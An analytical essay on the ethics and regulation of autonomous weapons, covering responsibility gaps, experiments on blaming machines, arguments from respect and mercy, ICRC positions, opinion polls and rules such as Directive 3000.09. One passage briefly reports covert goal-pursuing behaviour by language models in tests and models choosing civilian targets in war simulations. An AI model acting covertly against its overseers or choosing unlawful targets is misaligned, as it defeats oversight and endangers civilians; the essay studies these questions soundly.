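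Bellaby agrees that people remain responsible for machines that follow a given framework, but regards this as an objection to using them. As a machine learns, its operators become further removed from the actual decision, so they have to answer for actions that they can neither control nor reasonably predict. He gives the example of signature strikes, in which forces attack unidentified people because their behaviour fits a pattern. If a drone learned such patterns and applied them itself, its operators would be responsible for killing people whom nobody had chosen, and might be unable to say why those people were killed.

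### A machine whose life would matter

The responsibility gap would close if a machine became a full moral agent, but then the main reason for building it might disappear. Armies want machines partly so that fewer soldiers die. A machine we could fairly punish would have to suffer in a way that mattered morally, so Sparrow argues that its destruction should concern us as much as a soldier's death. Sending it to war in a soldier's place would put one life at risk to protect another of equal value.

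Such a machine might still distinguish civilians from fighters better than a soldier, or win with fewer casualties on both sides. If its makers could restore its mind from a copy, losing its body might be more like an injury than a death, although it is hard to say whether the restored machine would be the same individual. None of this would entitle an army to treat the machine as equipment. Robillard adds that it could be seriously wrong to switch off a genuine agent, reprogram it or make it fight our wars. An army that designed such agents to be willing soldiers would still have to explain why that was better than conscription.

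Bellaby opposes using them for a different reason. He argues that a machine that can reflect on its instructions may reject them, which makes it too unpredictable to be a weapon. But armies already rely on people who can reject instructions, and the law requires soldiers to refuse plainly criminal orders. A machine that refused to bomb prisoners would be better than one that obeyed. The stronger objection is that an army would know far less about what the machine might refuse to do, or do instead, than about what its soldiers might.

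### Whom people blame

Philosophers disagree about whether anyone could properly blame a machine, but psychologists can test whether people do. *AI in the Sky* (Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz, 2019) adapts the plot of the film *Eye in the Sky*. Commanders have approved a missile strike on terrorists preparing a suicide bombing, but the strike may kill a child. In different versions, a human pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI system either launches the strike or cancels it.

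The researchers recruited 720 participants online for the first experiment. Of those who read about the drone, 51% rejected the idea that a machine could make a moral decision, as did 29% of those who read about the AI. Some wrote, for example, that the machine was merely programmed. Most of the participants who rejected the idea gave the machine little or no blame, and the researchers left everyone who rejected it out of the main analysis.

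Among the rest, more people thought it wrong for the pilot to cancel (26%) than to launch (15%), while fewer thought it wrong for the machines to cancel (20%) than to launch (28%). Participants also rated blame from 0 to 100. After the researchers adjusted for overall differences between agents and between decisions, the pilot received 7.2 points more blame for cancelling than for launching, and the machines received 7.2 points less. A second experiment, with 549 people and only the AI as the machine, produced a similar gap of 9.6 points in each direction. Both effects were small by the usual statistical measure.

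Participants did not seem to hold machines to a different standard. Whether the agent was a pilot, a drone or an AI, between 80% and 83% said it should launch the strike. Malle and colleagues think people saw the pilot as part of a chain of command, so he had a better excuse for carrying out an approved strike and a worse one for cancelling it.

A third experiment, with 556 people, gave some support to this explanation. When the researchers mentioned only once that the drone was autonomous, the difference between drone and pilot was no longer statistically significant. Some participants were told that the commanders had given the pilot full authority to decide. They blamed the pilot 8.5 points more for cancelling than for launching, compared with over 20 points for the ordinary pilot, but this reduction fell just short of statistical significance.

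Malle and Scheutz (2021), in *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?*, review this line of research and again report that many people will judge a machine's life-and-death decisions morally and apply the same norms to it as to a person. *How Humans Judge Machines* reports, from dozens of experiments in the United States, that people judge machines mainly by the harm they cause but judge other people by both harm and intention. If so, many people already judge a machine somewhat as the reasonable-risk standard does, by its results, even when they are willing to blame it.

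These experiments are good evidence of how people react to short stories, but weak evidence about who is responsible. *Robots to Blame?* argues that blaming robots fails the rational conditions for blame and is itself wrong, even if people are inclined to do it. People's reactions also depend on things that should not matter. UNC's *When robots commit wrongdoing, people may incorrectly assign the blame* describes an article arguing that people are more likely to see a mind in a robot that looks human. If so, a manufacturer could divert blame from itself by making a weapon look human.

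The most useful figures for the threshold question may be the shares of people who refused to treat the machine as a moral agent. In the same story, with the same choice, 51% refused when the machine was described as a drone and 29% when it was described as an AI. The public is therefore divided about whether a machine can make a moral decision at all, and people's answers depend on how the machine is described. A ministry could not settle where the threshold lies by asking the public. It should still expect many people to blame the machine after a bad attack, and should make sure that this does not end the investigation.

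### What the systems of 2026 may meet

*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that critics define autonomous weapons too broadly and ignore how armies develop and use them. The label "autonomous weapon" does not indicate which of these thresholds a system meets, since it covers both Harpy and drones with learned recognition.

Those drones have the strongest case for passing Sparrow's 2016 test. A network like Shaya's, which relied on the background of radar images, could work as its makers intended and still leave them unsure why it had picked a target. But Shaya could explain the network's answers by pointing to clues in the images, without mentioning beliefs or aims. Such a drone therefore leaves the kind of uncertainty Sparrow describes, but explaining its behavior does not clearly require the intentional stance.

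The behaviour of language models is much easier to explain by reasons. The covert behaviour in the tests by OpenAI and Apollo Research would be difficult to describe without mentioning goals, so those models probably pass Sparrow's test, at least in experiments. It is much less certain that they can revise their ends. A model that pursues a goal by a method nobody wanted has only chosen a means. To show that a model had revised its ends, researchers would need to see it replace a goal for reasons of its own and keep the new one in varied situations. They would also need to rule out that it was following some other part of its training.

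Payne's simulated nuclear crises give some support to the idea that an opponent might have to treat a language model as a strategist, but the opponents in those games were other models, not soldiers. The models in Drinkall's simulations also chose civilian targets, so an enemy could not safely assume that they had accepted the laws of war. The models might pass the part of Ohlin's test about beliefs and desires but fail the part about shared rules.

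There is no good public evidence that any system meets Sparrow's conditions for full moral agency. A model can write that it regrets an attack, but it learned to write from text by people who feel regret, so its words alone are weak evidence of whether it can suffer. Experiments on general-purpose models are also weak evidence about the systems that armies use.

### A sharp line on a gradual scale

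All four thresholds depend on abilities that can grow gradually. A weapon's behavior might become slightly harder to explain with every update, and no single update would seem to turn a tool into an agent. This does not make the distinction meaningless. A healthy adult is clearly responsible for her actions and a two-year-old clearly isn't, even though nobody can name the day on which a child becomes responsible.

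A gradual increase in machine autonomy does pose a problem for Sparrow's account of the responsibility gap. Suppose we rate a machine's autonomy from 0 to 10, and the commander's share of responsibility falls by 10 percentage points with each step. If the machine bears no responsibility until it reaches 10, then no one bears half of the responsibility at 5, or 90% of it at 9. At 10, the machine bears all of it. It would be odd if one small increase in autonomy closed the largest gap. We could avoid the jump by letting the machine's share grow gradually too, much as we hold a fifteen-year-old more responsible than a ten-year-old. Or we could deny, as Ohlin does, that there is a fixed amount of responsibility to divide, in which case the commander's share need not fall.

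Lawmakers often draw sharp lines on gradual scales for practical reasons. A country may let people vote at 18 although some are ready at 16 and others never are. Age works because officials can check it easily and it is roughly related to maturity. Machine cognition has no equally good proxy. The number of parameters in a model or the computing power used to train it would be easier to measure than its agency, but a large model may do nothing except recognise ships.

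A rule could instead name a particular ability, for example by forbidding any weapon that can change its own objective after launch. Engineers could test for some versions of that ability, and armies would have little reason to object, since no commander wants a weapon that can abandon its assigned mission. For the same reason, the rule would restrict very little. It would allow a drone with learned recognition to search a town for people to attack, as long as the drone could not change that objective.

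## Whether delegation is wrong even when it lowers the risk

Suppose an army has to clear enemy infantry from a range of hills where some farmers still live. The best human force it could send, including drones with operators, would wrongly kill about eight farmers and two soldiers trying to surrender. An autonomous weapon would wrongly kill about three farmers and one surrendering soldier. Testers have good evidence for both estimates, every group in the hills is safer with the weapon, and a named general will answer for the operation. The weapon therefore meets the condition that r2 be lower than r1, even if supervised drones count as part of the human force.

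Such a weapon may never exist. In *Morally Repugnant Weaponry*, Leveringhaus (2022) finds it hard to see how a machine could ever judge who is a combatant, and treats the assumption that it could as an idealisation. The assumption is useful here because anyone who grants it and still objects to the weapon must object to delegation itself rather than its results.

### Who could still complain

The farmers have little reason to complain about the risk itself, but they may object to how the army lowered it. The British organisation Article 36 describes one such problem in *Targeting people* (2019). An army can make a crude weapon safer by ordering everyone out of an area and treating whoever stays as a target. A farmer who stays with his animals may then have to show that he is a civilian, although the attacker must by law presume that he is. He could reasonably resent that even if fewer farmers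 died overall.

The soldiers the machine replaces have a weaker complaint, since they no longer have to risk their lives or kill anyone. They lose the chance to spare an enemy, but that loss matters mostly to the enemy.

The law allows an attacker to kill enemy infantry, and r1 and r2 leave them out unless they surrender or are too badly wounded to fight. They can't complain about being attacked, but Simpson and Müller consider whether they could complain about being attacked by a robot. Philosophers have offered three main arguments that they could, or at least that something is wrong with killing them this way.

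### Nagel on fighting someone as a person

The argument from respect begins with Nagel's *War and Massacre* (1972), an essay on the Vietnam War about limits that hold even when breaking them would do more good than harm. Nagel argues that hostility should be directed at the person who provoked it and at what that person did to provoke it. For example, a passenger who thinks a taxi driver has overcharged him may argue about the fare, but he shouldn't mock the driver's accent or flatten a tyre, because these have nothing to do with the fare.

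Nagel holds, roughly, that whatever we intentionally do to a person must be "aimed at him as a subject", and that he should be able to recognise himself as its object. A soldier who fires a machine gun at a man throwing grenades at him meets this condition. He does not meet it if he shoots the man's wife and children to distract him, even if the distraction works. When the condition isn't met, Nagel argues, killing becomes like a bureaucratic operation. He uses the same idea to explain why some weapons are wrong to use even against soldiers. Expanding bullets do far more damage than is needed to stop a man fighting, so using them is an attack on the man and not only on the soldier.

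Sparrow extends this to autonomous weapons. His argument can be set out as follows:

1. Killing an enemy is compatible with respect for his humanity only if it is part of a relation between persons.
2. When an autonomous weapon chooses whom to attack, no person stands in that relation to the victim.
3. Therefore, killing him with such a weapon fails to respect his humanity, however accurate the weapon is.

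If this argument is sound, the six lives saved in the hills do not settle whether delegation is wrong. Nagel accepts that extreme circumstances can leave someone no choice but to break such a rule, but he thinks breaking it still isn't justified.

It is less clear that Nagel's principle supports the argument. He does not require the attacker to face the victim, and his examples mostly concern whether the attack responds to something relevant about the person. A weapon that attacks only riflemen in a defended trench is directed at what makes them dangerous.

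Nagel also tentatively suggests asking whether the attacker could justify the act to the victim. A soldier can tell an enemy he bayonets, "It's either you or me," but nobody could justify burning the people of Hiroshima to them by saying it gave their government a reason to surrender. In the hills, the general could tell each farmer that she sent the machine because it made him safer. She could tell an infantryman that he was holding ground her army needed. That would not comfort him much, but she could give him no better justification if she had used artillery.

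### Is the machine the killer or the means of killing?

Sparrow sees a difficulty in his own second premise. It treats the machine as the killer, which seems wrong if the machine is not a moral agent. We could equally regard it as a tool that the officer who launches it uses to kill people. The relation of respect that matters would then be between the officer and the victims, and nothing seems to rule that out. An officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 km away rarely knows who is there. Someone who lays a mine cannot know who will step on it, because that has not yet been determined. If a relation of respect is possible in those cases, it should be possible with an autonomous weapon.

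*Spotlight Panel on Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Conroy, 2024) defends the tool view in remarks to a Red Cross conference. Conroy describes the weapons as extensions of human will, so if they are monstrous, the people who use them are the monsters. Sparrow replies that this fits badly with praise for the machines' ability to make complex decisions without an operator. He suggests that a machine might have enough agency, or something like it, to interrupt the officer's intention without being a moral agent. But he suspects that this depends on a richer kind of autonomy than his own definition requires, and expects at least some of the weapons now in development to have no agency.

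| If the weapon is | The killer is | Respect for the victim | The objection depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tool | The officer | Possible, as with a cruise missile | What people take to be disrespectful |
| A partial agent | Unclear | Perhaps missing | The claim that the machine interrupts the officer's intention |
| A full moral agent | The machine, perhaps with the officer | Possible, if the machine can respect people | The machine's own attitude |

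The strong version of the argument therefore applies only to the middle row, because a machine that was fully a person could presumably respect its enemies or fail to, as soldiers do. Sparrow placed the responsibility gap in the same row, and there is little evidence that any weapon in use belongs there. For a drone that matches camera images to categories, the tool view seems right. If so, the strong version does not apply to the weapons that armies are most likely to buy soon.

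### Artillery and high-altitude bombing

Critics of the respect argument often compare autonomous weapons with artillery. Leveringhaus distinguishes the large choice to program a weapon to attack enemy combatants, which a person makes, from the small choice to attack one combatant rather than the two beside him, which the machine makes. He doubts that the small choice affects anyone's dignity. When a gunner fires a mortar at an enemy position, the only explanation for why one man died and another lived is that the first was a combatant in the wrong place. The same explanation applies to a man the machine picks.

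One could reply that the gunner at least knows what it is to live and to die. Leveringhaus answers with the example of the NATO pilots who bombed Serb forces from 15,000 feet in 1999. They received coordinates, released their bombs and flew home without seeing the people they killed, and he thinks they were probably not focused on the value of human life. If a killing violates dignity whenever the killer isn't thinking about the victim's life, then much of the killing in modern war violates it. He concludes that either all these ways of killing threaten dignity, which would support pacifism, or none of them does.

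*Robots and Respect: A Response to Robert Sparrow* (2016), published in the same journal as Sparrow's article, likewise calls the contrast between autonomous and accepted weapons illusory. Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves, who wrote it, are not simply defenders of autonomous weapons, since both had helped write the right-reasons argument against them a year earlier.

The comparison is strong but imperfect. A mortar shell kills whoever is near it, whereas an autonomous weapon selects a person because he matches a description. This could count in the machine's favour under Nagel's principle, since the machine responds to something about the person, such as his rifle. Opponents think the matching is itself demeaning. Christof Heyns, then a UN expert on unlawful killings, said that people become "zeros and ones in the digital scopes of weapons". The objection has some force. Someone turned down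 for a loan by a formula may feel worse treated than someone who loses a lottery, because the formula is meant to assess him. But a sniper ordered to shoot anyone with a radio also applies a description, and few people think his victims die without dignity for that reason.

### If disrespect is a matter of convention

Sparrow's second version of the argument works even if the weapon is only a tool. Some acts are disrespectful because people understand them that way. Mutilating an enemy's corpse causes him no pain, yet it is a war crime because of the contempt it expresses. What counts as mutilation varies between societies, but the duty to respect the dead is much more stable. Sparrow thinks public hostility to autonomous weapons reflects a similar understanding, that sending a robot to kill people treats them like vermin.

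Defenders sometimes reply that a Hellfire missile kills in the same way whether a crewed helicopter or an autonomous drone fires it. Sparrow points out that on the tool view the officer's weapon is the whole drone, not just the missile. An officer who uses the drone has therefore used a different means from one who uses the helicopter, though the two deaths may feel the same.

Simpson and Müller expect the convention to change. Shoppers resisted self-checkout machines at first but soon got used to them, and people will probably get used to robots too. Artillery might once have seemed a disrespectful way to kill, but hardly anyone would object to it on those grounds now. They note that Nagel himself allowed for convention when he remarked that a punch in the mouth is an insult as well as an injury because of how our culture regards it.

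This prediction may be wrong. Sparrow observes that people once widely accepted chemical weapons and rejected them only after a period of argument. Familiarity can strengthen a taboo as well as weaken it. Checkout machines are also a poor guide, because shoppers use them every week, while most people will never encounter an autonomous weapon unless one attacks them. Simpson and Müller acknowledge that people might never come to see the weapons as normal because their use is restricted.

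Even if the convention lasts, it may not be strong enough to decide the case in the hills. Refusing to mutilate corpses seldom leads to anyone's death, whereas refusing to use the machine would lead to about six deaths. If the only thing wrong with the machine is what its use expresses, the farmers could fairly ask why they should die to avoid an insult to the infantry. An army could also change what the use of the weapon expresses, at least in part, by explaining its choice. The convention is a better reason for a treaty where the machines save few or no lives.

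It is also unclear whose conventions should be used to judge whether killing by machine is insulting. If people in the attacking country see the machine as an ordinary tool, but the people it attacks feel they are being treated as pests, the victims' view seems to matter more because the insult would be to them. But an army that deferred to every belief about honourable death would have to give up many ordinary weapons.

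### Killing for the right reasons

Purves and colleagues think that two good objections support the common aversion to these weapons. One is the claim that nobody can write moral judgement down as rules. The other would apply even to a machine whose choices were as good as a person's or better:

1. Someone who kills in war should do so for the reasons that justify the killing.
2. A machine cannot act for those reasons.
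3. Therefore, something is wrong with each killing by a machine, even when the victim is a legitimate target.

They support the first premise with the example of a racist soldier. His country is defending itself against an invasion, and the invaders mostly belong to an ethnic group he hates. He joins up to kill them. He follows every rule on distinction and proportionality, though not because he cares about the rules, and kills only people he may lawfully kill. Many of us would still think something is wrong with how he acts, and that his army should send a better-motivated soldier if it can. A machine does not hate anyone, so it is closer to a soldier who feels nothing about killing, but that soldier would not be acting for the right reasons either.

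Philosophers have long disagreed about whether motives matter this much. Leveringhaus describes one tradition, derived from Thomas Aquinas, in which the morality of a killing depends partly on the killer's intentions. In another, it depends on whether the victim has made himself liable to attack, for example by being responsible for an unjust threat. On the second view, the racist soldier has a bad character but does not wrong the invaders by shooting them, and a machine that shot the same people would not wrong them either.

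Whether the machine is a tool matters here too. Nobody complains that a bullet lacks the right reasons, because we look for reasons in the person who fired it. If the general launched the weapon to defend her country, her reasons could be the right ones. A supporter of the argument can reply that her reasons are too broad. She had a reason to attack riflemen in the hills but no reason to attack this particular man, and no one else considered him. That is true, but no one considered the particular man killed by the mortar either.

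The example of the racist soldier also shows how limited the conclusion is. Suppose his side can send either a platoon of men like him, who will wrongly kill four people, or a platoon of decent men, who will wrongly kill ten. The farmers would surely want the first platoon, and it is hard to say they would be wrong. Purves and colleagues claim that a machine's decisions would be deficient in at least one respect, but those decisions could still be better overall. The objection is more useful as a tie-breaker, giving an army some reason to send people if people and machines would do equally well.

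The objection that autonomous weapons cannot act for the right reasons may also condemn self-driving cars, since a car that swerves towards one pedestrian to avoid five does not act for moral reasons either. Purves and colleagues hope that their objections do not condemn such cars. The obvious difference is that a car's makers do not design it to kill. But if acting for the right reasons matters whenever lives are at stake, that difference can reduce the problem but not remove it.

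### The chance to hold fire

During the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell had a clear shot at an enemy soldier who was running along a trench half-dressed, holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell did not fire, and later wrote that a man holding up his trousers is visibly a fellow creature, and you don't feel like shooting at him.

Leveringhaus bases his own argument on a soldier's choice not to fire. Soldiers have often declined to fire on an enemy, even under orders. An autonomous weapon may be unpredictable about when, where and whom it attacks, but once it has selected a person it will carry out its program, so using it removes the last point at which somebody could reconsider. Leveringhaus himself raises three difficulties for this argument.

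Leveringhaus argues that pity or mercy can be a good reason not to kill the running soldier, even though the soldier had no right to be spared and the machine may therefore take nothing from him that he was owed. Morality involves more than rights, and killing in war is often permissible without being desirable, particularly when a man has done nothing except be in the wrong place.

The loss described in this argument may also predate autonomous weapons, because a bomber pilot at 15,000 feet would never have seen the trousers. But the pilot still has to decide whether to release the bomb, and somebody supervising a weapon can still stop it. Leveringhaus accepts that a supervisor may have very little real ability to intervene. He thinks nearly the same criticism then applies to the supervised weapon, and to a larger number of established weapons than people usually admit.

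Finally, if nobody has a right to this chance of mercy, saving lives can outweigh it. Leveringhaus grants this, but he claims that losing human agency is a real loss and that the humanitarian gain must be large to make up for it.

Part of the loss is measurable. Suppose the human force in the hills could lawfully attack 55 infantrymen. It would kill 50 and spare five out of pity, while the machine would kill all 55.

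| | Human force | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful deaths | 10 | 4 |
| Lawful deaths | 50 | 55 |
| All deaths | 60 | 59 |

The machine still causes fewer wrongful deaths, but almost all of the reduction in total deaths is gone. If it wrongly killed eight people instead of four, it would kill 63 people in all, three more than the soldiers. Comparing r1 and r2 would not show this, because the comparison leaves out people who may lawfully be killed. An army that claims to save lives should therefore count the enemies its soldiers would have spared.

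Discretion can also lead to cruelty. A soldier who is free to spare a running man can in practice shoot a prisoner too, and the surveys Arkin cites show how often soldiers mistreat people. An army could also program some mercy in advance by instructing the machine not to attack anyone who is running away or unarmed. Such a rule might have saved the man in the trench, but it would not cover cases that nobody foresaw, and nobody would have felt pity for him in particular. That lack of pity probably does not matter if he survives either way.

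Of the three arguments, this one seems the most useful for judging actual weapons. It doesn't depend on the machine being an agent, and it explains why a weapon that someone can really stop is better than one that nobody can. It also provides a reason, which the risk argument lacks, to require r2 to be well below r1 and not merely below it. Reducing wrongful deaths from ten to nine might not justify giving up all chance of mercy, but reducing them from ten to four more plausibly would.

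### The ICRC's case

In August 2017, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) brought together several of these philosophers, including Sparrow and Leveringhaus. The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) reports the discussion and adds the organisation's own conclusions. It treats human agency, dignity and moral responsibility as closely connected.

The ICRC's account of agency depends on what the user of a weapon specifies. The operator of a remotely controlled drone chooses to attack a particular vehicle, at a particular corner, at that moment. The user of an autonomous weapon supplies a technical description of a type of target, an area and a period of time. The user therefore does not know exactly what the weapon will attack, where or when, and arguably does not intend each specific attack. On dignity, the ICRC reports the view that it matters whether a person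 is killed, but also how, and by what process someone made that decision.

The ICRC accepts that landmines involve a primitive form of delegation, and it reports doubts about whether there is a clear point at which the decision passes from a person to a machine. It proposes that states agree that some minimum of human control is necessary, and then work out what that requires: supervision and the ability to switch the weapon off, predictable behaviour, and limits on targets, places and times. This avoids the dilemma about tools and killers, since a state can require an off switch without first settling which of the two the machine is.

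In 2018 the ICRC thought these concerns were most acute for weapons that target people directly, and that they might rule such weapons out. In May 2021 it went further and recommended that states prohibit autonomous weapons designed or used to apply force against people, prohibit those whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict, and regulate the rest. It repeated the call for new rules in a joint appeal with the UN Secretary-General in October 2023.

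Article 36 also supports a ban on targeting people, and adds a concern about fairness. A program may select people by features they cannot change, such as sex or apparent age, whereas a soldier can take off a uniform. If a weapon treated every man of military age as more likely to be a fighter, civilian men of that age would have less protection than other civilians. This objection is strong, but it is partly about risk, because it describes a group whose r2 might be higher than its r1.

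Dignity alone does not easily explain why autonomous weapons should be allowed to target objects but not people. A weapon that destroys a tank usually kills its crew, as the ICRC acknowledges, and the crew have as much dignity as an infantryman. One answer is that the weapon is aimed at the tank, which is the threat, and the crew die because they are inside it. But an infantryman with an anti-tank missile is just as much of a threat. The distinction makes more sense if risk also counts. Tanks are easier to recognise than fighters, and fewer civilian objects look like them. A farmer carrying a spade, by contrast, can be mistaken for a fighter. A ban on targeting people would then rest on both dignity and risk, which together are a reasonable basis for a rule even if neither is decisive alone.

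### What surveys measure

In most polls, people oppose autonomous weapons, and oppose them more than remotely controlled ones. The ICRC summarises several of these polls. In a 2011 study, 81% of respondents opposed autonomous weapons and 53% opposed remotely controlled ones. In 2015 the Open Roboethics Initiative surveyed about 1,000 people from 49 countries, and 67% wanted to ban all types of autonomous weapons. A 2017 Ipsos poll of 11,500 people in 25 countries found 56% against and 24% in favour, with opposition ranging from 31% in India to 69% in Russia.

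The 2015 survey also asked people to imagine being the target, and 60% said they would rather be attacked by a remotely controlled weapon than by an autonomous one. Of the results in these polls, this is the closest to the infantryman's complaint. But the respondents may have thought that an operator would be more likely to notice a surrender, or less likely to hit their neighbours. People in the 2011 study gave various reasons, including doubts about the technology, a wish to keep someone responsible, and the belief that people should always make life-or-death decisions. Only some of these reasons would still apply to a machine that made fewer mistakes.

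An experiment can separate aversion to autonomy from fear of accidents by varying autonomy and risk independently. Suppose researchers randomly assign people to three groups and get the following results, which are invented for illustration. When an operator controls the strike and the chance of hitting the wrong target is 5%, 70% approve. When a machine controls it at the same risk, 50% approve. When the machine's risk is 1%, 68% approve. The gap of 20 percentage points between the first two groups measures aversion to autonomy at equal risk, and the rise of 18 points shows how much of that aversion a safer machine could overcome. Real participants may not believe the stated risk, in which case some of the apparent aversion to autonomy is still fear of accidents.

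*Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (Horowitz, 2016) reports two survey experiments in the United States, which found that opposition depended heavily on context. Americans became more willing to develop autonomous weapons if other countries or armed groups were developing them, and more willing to use them if this would protect American troops. The study is good evidence that people's answers to a question about killer robots without context do not reflect fixed principles, but protecting troops is a different benefit from protecting civilians.

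Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka tested the moral objections more directly in *Algorithmic Aversion?* (2024), a survey experiment with a large American sample. Attitudes depended significantly on whether people believed autonomous weapons were more prone to error than human-operated ones. The researchers found only limited evidence that concern about dignity increased opposition. This suggests that much of the hostility in earlier polls, at least among Americans, was about accidents.

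Other evidence suggests that some people do object to the process. The ICRC also describes a 2017 study of the American public and Dutch defence ministry staff, which compared autonomous weapons with human-operated drones whose attacks had the same consequences. Lack of respect for human dignity was one of the main objections to the autonomous weapons, and soldiers and civilians were about equally concerned. Yet the ministry's staff considered the two kinds of weapon equally fair.

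### From aversion to wrongness

Leveringhaus warns against relying on disgust, because people are sometimes disgusted by harmless things and untroubled by serious wrongs. A poll cannot show that Nagel's principle is true, or that a killing must be done for the right reasons. Even if 90% of people believed that an operator's presence made a strike respectful, they could be wrong, as majorities have been about who deserves respect.

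Polls matter more to Sparrow's argument from convention, because shared attitudes help determine what an act expresses. But the overall level of opposition is weak evidence that people regard the weapons as an insult to human life, since they may simply expect more accidents. A survey has to rule that out, and the better experiments suggest that this expectation explains much of the opposition. Opposition is also 31% in one country and 69% in another, which makes it hard to speak of one shared convention.

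Aversion may matter even if it is mistaken. Simpson and Müller compare it to preferring to pay a higher price rather than a lower one that includes tax; someone might likewise prefer a higher risk of death from a soldier to a lower risk from a robot. Simpson and Müller think that if many people felt this strongly, it could be in everyone's interest to give up the technology, or at least to demand that it never attack the wrong person. That would be a harm to weigh against the lives saved. It would be greatest among people who had to live beneath the machines, so their survey answers would be more informative than those of Americans reading a short story about a distant war.

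The law gives public attitudes some standing through the Martens Clause, which first appeared in the Hague Convention of 1899. Where no treaty covers a case, the clause protects civilians and combatants under "the principles of humanity" and the dictates of public conscience. Lawyers disagree about whether breaching the clause can make a weapon illegal or whether the clause only guides new rules. The ICRC, which relies on the clause, says that public opinion is not necessarily the same as public conscience. Conscience presumably involves reflection, so a better measure of it might be what people conclude after they have heard the case of the ten deaths and the four and had time to argue about it.

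## Risk limits, prohibitions and human judgement in current rules

Governments have begun to write rules for autonomous weapons without agreeing on whether delegating attack decisions is wrong in itself. Some rules limit the risk a weapon may impose, such as those that set maximum failure rates for mines. Others apply only to weapons with a particular capability, or require people to exercise judgement over the use of force. A weapon that is acceptable under one approach can therefore be illegal under another.

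### Scoring the risk from a Harpy

*A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, proposes a way for states to work out how much risk is too much. It adapts the method from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, because the risks of climate change and of autonomous weapons both have many interacting causes and depend heavily on the place. If a force wanted to send a Harpy to destroy an enemy radar near a coastal town, the assessors would proceed roughly as follows.

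1. They list what could cause harm (hazard), who and what is within its reach (exposure), what makes those people or things easy to hurt (vulnerability) and what could limit the damage (response). Here the hazard includes a sensor that cannot tell who is beside a radar. The townspeople and the harbour's civilian radar are exposed, and residents who cannot leave are especially vulnerable. Responses include a shorter flight and a smaller search area.
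2. They consider how these factors make one another worse, and add outside risks, such as political pressure to use the weapon before testing is complete. They also count the risks of regulation, which might keep a weapon that spares civilians out of use.
3. They rate the severity and likelihood of the harm and look up the result in a matrix.
4. They adjust the result for the quality of their evidence.
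5. They weigh the remaining risk against the importance of using the weapon.

Blanchard and colleagues offer this matrix as an illustration:

| Severity | 0–20% likely | 20–40% | 40–60% | 60–80% | 80–100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Low | High | High | Extreme | Extreme |
| Serious | Negligible | High | High | Extreme | Extreme |
| Moderate | Negligible | Low | High | High | High |
| Light | Negligible | Negligible | Low | High | High |
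| Minimal | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible |

If the assessors think there is a 10% chance that the Harpy will hit the harbour radar, and that the deaths there would be "major" harm, the risk is low. But if they have tested the weapon only in empty desert, their evidence is weak. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that a weakly supported estimate in the lowest probability band can be equivalent to a well-supported one in the next band, which would make the risk high. This is a sensible way to handle poor test data, but it works only if the assessors know the data are poor.

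For the last step, they borrow a formula from the legal philosopher Robert Alexy:

W = (I × A) ÷ (C × B)

I is how badly the weapon interferes with a principle such as distinction, and C is how much its use matters in this case. A and B are the general weights of the principle and of the military interest. A higher W favours protecting the principle. Blanchard and colleagues assign no values, because states have not agreed on any and the choice could look arbitrary. In a hypothetical case where A and B are equal, I is 4 and C is 2, W is 2. If a smaller search area cuts I to 1, W falls to 0.5 and the case for allowing the attack is much stronger.

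The matrix is too coarse to use as it stands. A 19% chance of serious harm counts as negligible, whereas under the American safety standard, a mishap is "remote" only if its probability is below one in 1,000. Blanchard and colleagues present the matrix as a starting point. Regulators could use narrower bands, but they would also have to decide how many uses to assess together. A 1% chance of major harm per flight is a low risk, but over 100 independent flights the chance of at least one such harm rises to 63%, which is an extreme risk.

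The formula also raises a moral problem, because a large enough military benefit can justify almost any risk to civilians. Simpson and Müller's conditions do not allow this, because they compare the risk to civilians only with the risk those civilians would otherwise face. Blanchard and colleagues want a forum of armed forces, civilians and humanitarian organisations to decide how much risk is tolerable, but they admit that it is hard to say who belongs to the global community the forum would represent. The people of the coastal town would presumably have a strong claim to be heard but little power to insist on it.

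### Thresholds that few weapons reach

The British defence ministry's 2017 definition reserves "autonomous" for systems that understand higher-level intent. This excludes both Harpy and a drone that compares camera images with learned categories, so a ban on autonomous weapons in this sense would still allow an army to send either over a town. The ministry's 2022 policy paper, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, relies less on this threshold. It calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, a category that includes much simpler machines.

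China set out a different threshold in a 2022 working paper for the Geneva talks, which listed five features of an unacceptable autonomous weapon:

- it is lethal;
- no person intervenes or exercises control at any point while it carries out its task;
- nobody can stop it once it has started;
- it kills regardless of the conditions, the situation or the target;
- it learns from its surroundings, so that its functions and abilities grow beyond human expectations.

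The list's effect depends on whether a weapon must have all five features to be unacceptable. If one were enough, the list would make an ordinary artillery shell unacceptable, because it is lethal and nobody can stop it once it is fired. If all five are necessary, which seems the more natural reading, a drone that hunts people in a crowded street is acceptable as long as someone can switch it off. The list would then rule out very little that an army might want. A weapon that kills regardless of its target is already illegal because it is indiscriminate.

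China's criterion about learning addresses a real danger, since a weapon that keeps learning after its trials may no longer behave as it did in them. But most recognition software finishes learning before deployment. Shaya's network did not learn during its tests, yet its accuracy fell steeply when the background changed. The criterion would not cover a weapon that surprises its users in this way.

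### How the Pentagon approves an autonomous weapon

Directive 3000.09 does not prohibit any type of autonomous weapon. The 2023 text, still the latest public version, requires these weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each strike. A commander can also exercise judgement by deciding where to send the weapon, for how long and against what.

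Senior officials review a new autonomous weapon twice. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering must approve it, together with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They check that the weapon is designed to stay within the time and area the commander intends, and to stop or ask for further instructions if it cannot. They also require a plan for realistic testing, measures to reduce the likelihood and consequences of failures, and a preliminary legal review.

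The second review comes before the weapon enters service, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research. By then, the developers must have tested the weapon under realistic conditions, the military must have prepared training and procedures that operators can follow, and lawyers must have completed their review. If the military need is urgent, the deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review but not the legal review.

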